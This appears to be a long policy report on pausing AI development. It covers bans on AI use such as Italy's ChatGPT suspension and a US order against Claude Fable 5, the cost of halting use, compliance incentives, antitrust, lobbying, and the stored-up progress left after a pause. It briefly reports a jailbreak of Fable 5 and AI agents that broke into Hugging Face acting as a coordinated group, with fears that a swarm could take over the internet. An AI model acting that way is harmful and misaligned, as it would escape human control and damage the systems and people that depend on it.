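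In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a programmer who belonged to an organisation had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day. The 50% figure is an estimated drop of 1.2 percentage points in that chance. The paper found no significant change in broader measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a larger sample. The newer paper found that less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of 2023 made many mistakes in code, and beginners took a long time to find them.

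*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners lost the most output during the suspension, nearly the opposite of the other study's conclusion, and that programmers took up fewer new programming languages. Its longer period makes it more useful for judging a halt, since the other study covered only four working days just before Easter, which left little time for effects on software to appear. But the two teams also measured output differently, and their results for beginners differ too much to be reconciled by averaging.

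Some Italians bypassed the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first study found that searches for virtual private networks and use of the Tor anonymity network both rose. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether people bypassing the block or switching to other tools could have distorted their results, and concluded that this probably had not happened. If they are wrong, ChatGPT was more valuable than they estimated.

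Investors seem to have taken the suspension more seriously than the programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian firms exposed to ChatGPT, meaning that it could do or assist with their work, to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the suspension, shares in the more exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, and small and new firms suffered most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

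The loss of ChatGPT for one month cannot explain a 9% fall by itself. If a firm's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, losing an entire month's profit should cut their value by only

1 / (12 × 15) ≈ 0.6%

Investors may have feared that Italy would regulate AI strictly for years. The shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which is consistent with that fear but also with some other problem at those firms. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on a narrower effect. Financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and their forecasts became less accurate.

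### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US case affected users around the world. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

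Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. As far as the company knew, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could already do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if no safeguard is perfect, a safety rule that allows no jailbreaks would block every new release, even if that was not its purpose.

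The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

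It is doubtful whether answering a question counts as an export. The rules treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers. The department has also classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules exempt compiled software even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

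The order shows how quickly a government can remove a model that only one company holds. Customers had no copy of the model to run, and a virtual private network could not restore access. But an export order is a poor basis for a general halt, even if it is lawful. This order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, so a company with a good identity check could have kept serving Americans.

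Compliance was almost complete. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5 for public work on GitHub. In the three days before the order, 82.3% of their proposed code changes were labelled as made with Fable 5's help. During the suspension, only 0.9% were, and some of those may have been mislabelled, since the labels are 96 to 99% accurate. Most of the developers moved to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best model.

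The developers' work hardly suffered. Hua compared them with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With access to Fable 5, the developers completed 1.4 percentage points more of their proposed changes within a week than without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may have been zero. They proposed about 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

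This measure would miss many kinds of harm. Developers completed more than 90% of their changes even before the release, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample Hua checked, developers had approved 95% of the changes themselves, so a completed change may still have been bad code. The study also doesn't cover security researchers or scientists, who might have needed Fable 5 more. But Hua found no improvement in the completion rate after five other model upgrades in 2026 either. She suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do.

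*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses with Fable 5 built into their products to search for every tool that might call the model, including any that switched to the latest version automatically. It also warned that moving work to another model might require fresh checks under customer contracts or industry rules. Nobody seems to have measured what this cost the businesses.

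Neither case comes close to a general ban. Italian programmers lost ChatGPT but could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. Fable 5 users switched to a model that scored 69% on a standard programming test, compared with Fable 5's 80%. Both suspensions were also too short for firms to reorganise. ChatGPT was four months old when it was suspended, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on either.

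### What a halt to use would cost

The AI companies' lost revenue is the easiest part to estimate. Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. A ban on general-purpose models would therefore reduce these two companies' revenue by around $117 billion a year. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers would also lose a good deal, but they don't report AI income in a way that is easy to add up. The companies would save some electricity, but they would still owe rent on most of their chips.

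Users would also lose whatever AI is worth to them beyond its price, which economists call consumer surplus. A rough estimate needs only the revenue, R, and the price elasticity of demand, e. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the surplus is

R / 2e

With an elasticity of 1, customers who pay $117 billion would lose about another $58 billion of benefit. With an elasticity of 2, they would lose $29 billion, and with 0.5, $117 billion. These figures exclude people who use AI for free. If 500 million of them would each have paid $5 a month to keep it, that adds $30 billion a year. The 500 million and the $5 are invented, and the true total could easily be several times higher.

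Lost output at work is another measure of much of the same loss, so adding it to the figures above would count that loss twice. Scaling down the 2030 gain in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario to the share of work that AI had changed by mid-2026 suggests that today's use adds a little over 0.5% to US output, or roughly $190 billion a year. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because AI's gain per task should be smaller now than in 2030.

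The same scenarios give some idea of how the cost would grow as the economy came to depend on AI.

| When use stops | Share of work AI has changed | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | About 0.5% |
| 2030, modest scenario | 4% | 1.6% |
| 2030, substantial scenario | 12% | 7.7% |
| 2030, extreme scenario | 30% | 24% |

The losses in the table assume that firms could go straight back to working as they would have without AI, but many could not. Imagine two call centres that each had 100 staff and handled 10,000 calls a week before AI. The first keeps its staff and gives them an AI assistant, which raises the total to 11,500. The second cuts its staff to 30 and has AI take the rest of the calls, so it still handles 10,000. If a halt removes the AI, the first firm falls back to 10,000 calls and loses 13% of its output. The second can handle only 3,000 and loses 70% until it has hired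 and trained 70 people, and its customers might leave before then.

Some evidence suggests that firms' gains from AI last long enough for firms to start depending on it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers at Microsoft who began using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot's command-line agent in January 2026. They compared the number of code changes these engineers completed per day with the number completed by colleagues who used neither tool. Output rose, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April. An earlier study of Cursor, another coding tool, found that the gains disappeared within months. The Microsoft results warrant some caution because the company owns GitHub and sells one of the tools studied.

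Hua found little loss when developers had to use the second-best model, whereas the Microsoft study found a lasting gain from having a coding agent at all. If both are right, ordinary programmers would lose very little at first if the newest models were withdrawn, but much more when the rule reached the last model that can do their job. This is only suggestive, because the two studies cover different people and both count finished changes without measuring their value. But it fits what happened after Fable 5 returned, when only 26.9% of the same developers' changes named it. The programmer Simon Willison suggests its price made it less popular.

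Advance notice would reduce the damage. With six months' notice, the second call centre could start hiring and hospitals could test their older software. However, people could also use that time to download open-weight models. A government worried about immediate danger would not want to wait, so it would impose the halt without notice, which would do the most damage.

### Would a halt protect jobs?

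People who worry about unemployment may regard some of these costs as benefits, because the second call centre would have to hire 70 people. They could argue that only halting use protects workers, since firms can keep replacing people with existing models while training is paused. A training halt could even speed up that replacement if companies used the freed chips to make inference cheaper.

The evidence that AI has already destroyed many jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment had not clearly fallen.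 Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These results are compatible if AI has mainly reduced openings for beginners in some occupations and some countries. The American gap is large, but it is a difference between two groups of young workers, so AI may not have caused all of it, and a halt might not close it. Some firms would hire juniors again, while others would leave the work undone or send it to a country outside the agreement. In the meantime, the AI companies and many of their business customers would lay people off. None of the studies of Italy's four-week suspension looked at hiring, and the suspension was too short to learn much about the effect on hiring.

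A halt might also take a useful tool away from the young workers it was supposed to help. If Bonabi and colleagues are right that beginners gain the most output from AI, a halt would make them less productive relative to experienced staff. That could make firms less willing to hire them, though firms that had used AI to do juniors' work would need them more.

The argument becomes stronger if AI goes on to replace many more people, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. A halt to use would prevent the resulting unemployment for as long as the halt lasted. But most of the disruption in that scenario comes from better models, which a training halt would also prevent. By the earlier rough estimate, the models of mid-2026 would produce only about 5 of the 32 percentage points of extra output. If job losses follow a similar pattern, a training halt would protect most of the threatened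 jobs and let people keep the AI they already use. A halt to use would also protect workers whose jobs existing models can do, but it would stop all the other uses too. Wage subsidies or retraining for those workers might well cost less.

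## Who would keep to each kind of pause

A party will keep to a pause if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain, and what it could gain depends on what it already has. The United States has a short lead over China in models and a long one in chips. A training halt would preserve the lead in models, a construction halt would preserve the lead in chips, and a halt to all use would cut off the income of both countries' AI companies.

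| Party | Frontier training halted | Construction halted | All use halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stays ahead, but cannot use its extra chips to pull further ahead | Keeps its lead in chips, loses building work | Loses the most AI income |
| China | Stays slightly behind, but can keep adding chips | Stays far behind in chips | Loses tools its government wants in wide use |
| Other states | Lose better models, which few of them planned to train | Lose little, except equipment exporters such as Taiwan | Lose tools made mostly abroad |
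| AI laboratories | Keep their customers | Pay more for scarce computing | Lose nearly all their income |
| Chipmakers | May lose some orders | Lose most orders | Lose most orders |
| Hyperscalers | Can build less and rent out freed chips | Can charge more for what they own | Own idle buildings and still owe the debts |

### The gap in models and the gap in chips

A training halt could erode the American lead in models. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would apply equally to a company with a million chips and one with 100,000, so American companies could no longer use their extra chips to train bigger models. Better training methods would then matter more, and Chinese laboratories have had a lot of practice at improving them. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how export controls and a shortage of capital have pushed these laboratories to get more out of each chip.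 They could also catch up with existing models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Americans would probably still be ahead after a halt of six months, but might not be after one of several years.

The gap in chips is much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough to break a training halt. But a forbidden run there would take about 14 times as long as at Colossus 2, giving other countries more time to respond.

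Chinese officials would have good reason to resent a construction freeze that locked in the American lead of about eight to one, but without a freeze the gap might widen. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast that Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Suppose the Americans start with 8 units of capacity and China with 1. If American capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, the Americans add 12 units. If China adds 4% as much, it gains about 0.5, and the ratio becomes

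20 / 1.5 ≈ 13 to 1

China would do better than that, because it also has other chipmakers and buys, rents and smuggles Nvidia chips. The forecast also comes from an Anthropic paper and supports that paper's case for keeping the democracies' lead in computing. But a Chinese official who believed the forecast should prefer a freeze now to one in two years. An official who expected Chinese chip factories to catch up would prefer to wait, since China has plenty of electricity for new data centres.

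A halt to all use would cost American companies more than Chinese ones, because the American companies sell more AI. It would also contradict a target China's State Council set in August 2025, for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Both governments would be tempted to exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies, where outsiders would find it hardest to check whether anyone was running a model.

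### What Amodei asked for, and who agreed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

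Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together as a fanatical group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

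*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis) publicly agreed the same day. Huamani and Chan reported that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Some of OpenAI's staff had already gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes one of them, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had shared safety standards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay.

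These positions mostly match the companies' interests. A laboratory keeps its customers during a training halt, while Nvidia might lose orders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a fair reason to question its motives, but its lead also makes it more likely to comply, because a company that likes its position has less to gain by cheating. Companies a little behind have the most to gain by cheating, which makes Musk's agreement more surprising, though it would not restrict him until somebody wrote a rule.

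Someone who agrees to slow AI development may still oppose stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Amodei's company, Anthropic, did delay its own next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

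A week later Amodei sounded more open to a pause. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last. He preferred national regulation, export controls on chips, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards, which he thought might gain one or two years. The two statements can be reconciled, because his fear that an authoritarian state will get ahead is an argument against stopping alone, and is much weaker if China stops too. His point about AI's benefits applies either way.

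### Washington, Beijing and London

The US government would currently refuse all three kinds of pause. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Trump also backed more data centres (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*), so a construction halt may be the hardest of the three for him to accept.

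The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal on 2 October, despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The White House had just set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the refusal was not total. In November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but most laws would still need Trump's signature, and a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

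China's government has not endorsed a pause either. In Parekh's summary of the September weekend, Washington and Beijing both declined to back one. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China published in July 2025, calls for cooperation on safety, but also faster development and wider access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at the same time. China did not offer to halt any AI activity in either the plan or Li's speech.

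Some Chinese researchers have asked for firmer limits. In March 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, signed a statement in Beijing with several leading Western scientists. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That is close to the limit on self-improvement that Amodei wants, so experts in the two countries agree to some extent, though their governments have not yet adopted that limit.

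Amodei would start with a smaller agreement. Huamani and Chan report that he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. He expected agreement on testing models before release to be harder, and on a speed limit for self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each country its deterrent. He also wants to keep the export controls in place while negotiating. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object to stopping training while the other side also limits their chips.

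Britain wants an agreement but has not asked for a pause. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Each of these could make a later pause easier to verify, but a country could agree to all of them without halting anything.

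Most other states train no frontier models, so a training halt would require little of them. They might still break it by renting land and power to someone else's project. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the United Nations begin work on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks helping to write the standards. This might improve compliance, because governments have less reason to evade rules they helped to write, but it would take longer than a deal between two countries.

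### The argument that everybody will cheat

Many people think no pause could hold, whatever governments sign. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would simply continue, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. The full argument has four premises:

- The country that builds much better AI first gains a lasting advantage.
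- Its rival cannot detect the attempt in time.
- Nobody can punish a great power enough to deter it.
- Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop alone, but disputes that the leader would gain a lasting advantage. He asks which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the idea that the first to build something like human-level AI wins. These are good objections, but a government may cheat because it believes in the advantage,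 even if the belief is wrong.

Violations would be easiest to detect under a halt to data-centre construction, because a data centre is large, and hardest to detect under a halt to all use, because people can run AI on a laptop.

Punishment may matter less than assumed in the argument, because the honest side can start building again if the other cheats. That threat works much better for a construction freeze than for a training halt.

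The last premise is the one that decides whether a pause can hold, and it depends on what leaders want. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

| | The other side pauses | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 3 | 0 |
| We build | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If building alone is worth 4, each government does better by building whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the pause collapses unless inspectors and penalties change the numbers. But a government that fears losing control of its own AI might value building alone at only 2, below the 3 it gets if both pause. It then wants to pause as long as it trusts the other side enough. If q is the chance that the other side pauses, pausing is worth 3q and building is worth

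2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

so pausing is better when q is above 1/2. Verification would help such a government by raising q, even if nobody ever punished a violation.

A joint pause is valued at 3 because it provides time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Some people in the laboratories already see the choice this way. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios in July, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that surviving it would require coordination. A president who considers the danger a hoax presumably values building alone at 4.

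Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to raise q by going first. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by the United States alone cannot be enough. His plan would work best with a Chinese government that also feared losing control. A government that valued building alone at 4 would use the pause to catch up, and the United States would have to notice this before it lost its lead.

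### Competition law

Companies that agreed to pause without waiting for governments would risk breaking the law. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and its managers up to ten years in prison. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering endangered the public. The court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies would have to make much the same argument.

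The antitrust risk differs between the three kinds of pause. If the hyperscalers agreed to stop building data centres, the price of computing would probably rise and they would profit, so the agreement would look like an ordinary cartel. An agreement to stop frontier training would deny customers better products, though prices might fall as companies used the freed chips to serve customers. An agreement to withdraw existing models would hurt the companies as well as their customers, but it would still restrict output.

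*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny. Anthropic had asked regulators what they would permit, and Amodei's September essay said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They may be right about much of what the companies want to do, but an agreed halt is different. Each company can admit evaluators on its own, and sharing the results of safety tests carries far less antitrust risk than agreeing not to train a model.

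Competition law would also make a private pact harder to keep. Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, so the other members could not sue a company for breaking its promise and resuming training. The US Justice Department normally declines to prosecute the first company to confess to a cartel, which would give a nervous member a good reason to leave early and report the others. A law ordering all the companies to stop would avoid both problems, because they would need no agreement with their rivals. Congress could also exempt a pact from competition law, as it did in the Defense Production Act of 1950 for some agreements that the government supervises.

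### Lobbying for and against

A pause would impose large losses on a few companies, while any benefits would be spread over billions of people, so the companies have much more reason to pay for lobbying. Suppose a chipmaker expects a construction halt to reduce its sales by $50 billion a year. If a $100 million campaign makes the halt one percentage point less likely, it protects an expected $500 million of sales a year. The same percentage point is worth 47 cents to someone who hopes the halt will save them $47 on their electricity bill.

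AI companies lobby for different things. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in 2026. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Amodei and Huang have disagreed all year over China and open-weight models. A training halt would probably divide the industry in a similar way. A construction halt would unite chipmakers, builders and the laboratories that are short of computing against it, though higher prices might tempt the hyperscalers to support it. A halt to all use would add most of the industry's customers to the opposition.

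Laboratories that do ask for limits meet suspicion from people who might otherwise support them. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the employees' July petition accused the signatories of trying to write rules that would suit their own companies, and of being naive about China. The critics also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop it when it could stop by itself.

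The public usually stays quiet, but data centres are the exception because their burdens also fall on a small group of people. Those who live beside a proposed site may have to put up with noise and a new power line, and they need to persuade only a town council or a few thousand voters. This helps explain why opponents won nearly all the local votes on data centres in November. The picture in national politics is less clear. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the midterm elections and AI safety groups had done well, but that AI had decided few contests outside local ones.

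This opposition makes a construction halt the easiest kind of pause to win votes for, at least in the United States. But voters might not keep supporting one for the sake of AI safety, since most of them were objecting to local problems that a developer could reduce or move elsewhere.

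## What happens when a pause ends

Chip factories and researchers keep working during a halt to frontier training. When it ends, developers have more chips than before and new methods that nobody has tried at full scale, and they can use both immediately. Many writers call the hardware and methods that build up during a pause an overhang. This report uses the term "stored-up progress".

Suppose governments halt frontier training for two years and nothing else. At the rates used earlier, computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient. At the end, developers have

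2.5² × 3² = 6.25 × 9 ≈ 56

times as much effective computation as at the start. GPT-4 took roughly 65 times as much computation as GPT-3, by the usual outside estimates, and OpenAI released those models nearly three years apart. Without the pause, developers would have had the same 56-fold increase, but in instalments, with new models to test along the way.

The amount depends on what else the pause forbids. In the table, 1 means no change since the start.

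| What stops for two years | Chips | Unused methods | Stored-up progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 6.25 | 9 | 56 |
| Frontier training, while chip growth slows to 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 | 9 | 20 |
| Frontier training and new computing capacity | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Frontier training, new chips and most research | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| New computing capacity only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 1.2 assumes that a ban slows research to a tenth of its normal speed. A construction halt that allows training leaves little unused progress to be released later, because developers use each new method as it arrives, though chipmakers could still stockpile chips. Stopping training, chip production and research together leaves the least to be released but causes the most disruption while it lasts. Under a halt to use that allowed training, developers would accumulate finished models, and the public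 might get two years' worth in a week after it ended.

The 56-fold estimate is probably too high for a training halt. Chip orders would probably fall unless customers wanted all the spare capacity, and methods might improve more slowly. If methods improved twofold a year and chips 1.5-fold, the total over two years would be 9-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the normal rate of improvement in methods at about 3.5-fold a year, but treats computation for experiments as the main input. If that is right, methods would improve less during a halt that also cut experiments. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that limits on computation alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically. Laboratories could also use their freed chips to run AI researchers, which might speed up the search for methods.

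Companies could also stockpile training data. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that companies told to use all their computing power to serve customers might generate data early for later use.

### Sudden progress

Opponents of a pause argue that progress builds up during it and makes AI more dangerous when development resumes. In the 2023 debate, according to Astral Codex Ten, they said that gradual progress lets people find faults in relatively simple systems, whereas a sudden jump presents them with a far more powerful one.

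Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the argument to Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Plan A, the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 while the world's computing capacity grows 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The scenario's creators estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would run about five times as fast with each tenfold increase in computing. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added computing would take about two weeks (5² = 25 times as fast). In 2040 it would take less than a day (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

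By the same rule, the 6.25-fold growth in chips during a two-year training halt would shorten a one-year explosion to a little over three months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, which would give about five months. Both rules are guesses, and neither accounts for the stored-up methods.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Forethought points out that somebody who already expects almost certain extinction loses little if it comes faster. Somebody who puts the risk at 10%, because a shortage of chips would keep progress slow, has much more to lose.

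Stored-up progress can also break a pause before its planned end, because a country that cheats benefits sooner. Gan models a country that starts six months behind a rival and secretly resumes development while the rival stays paused. The cheating country needs 12 months to catch up if it starts immediately, 8.6 if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two. In the main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the two governments after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months. These estimates depend on invented inputs, including computing capacity that doubles every six months, faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth assumed above.

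A fixed end date helps with this problem because a country that needs seven months to catch up gains much less by cheating when everyone may train again in six months. Based on Gan's numbers, a two-year pause would probably last its full term, while a three-year pause would need cheaper monitoring.

In another model by the same economist, faster progress after a pause could even reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of rapid development. A one-year pause at the beginning lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because developers then spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. But the model assumes that the speed of an increase in capability doesn't affect how dangerous it is, which opponents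 of a pause dispute. If faster increases are more dangerous, an early pause could raise the risk too.

### Slowing the restart

Governments could lift a halt gradually, raising the ceiling on training runs in steps and examining the resulting models each time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours continuing restraint at each level over a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Plan A also has a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together.

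A ceiling that counts only FLOP would have to start surprisingly low. Suppose the largest run before the pause used 10²⁶ FLOP. Methods are now nine times as efficient, so merely repeating that run would produce a ninefold jump. To limit the first jump to threefold, governments would have to set the ceiling at

(3/9) × 10²⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or a third of what developers had used before. Companies that had waited two years might find that hard to accept.

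Governments could also restrict how companies use their extra chips. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals reserves 70% of each company's computing for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. If a company had used half its chips for capability research before the pause and now has 6.25 times as many, its computing for that research would be

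(0.05 × 6.25) / 0.5 ≈ 0.63

times its former level. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would incidentally advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, which doubles the figure to 1.25. The rule could therefore offset most of the stored-up hardware, but it would not stop companies from using the stored-up methods.

A slow restart may be politically difficult. Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that as countries outside a pause caught up, pressure would grow to lift it quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that a staged restart would last after a partial agreement, but the argument is weaker if every serious competitor has joined.

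Capping chip production would reduce the problem at its source. Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres at first and letting software improve slowly. A government can add chips later, whereas destroying valuable existing ones would meet fierce resistance. But software methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought also concedes that larger models may be safer, because their reasoning is easier to read than that of models made more capable by new methods.

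Plan A would instead let each country destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the United States cheated, China would have to decide within days whether to destroy the American sites, knowing it would lose its own data centres in return. Forethought doubts China would do it.

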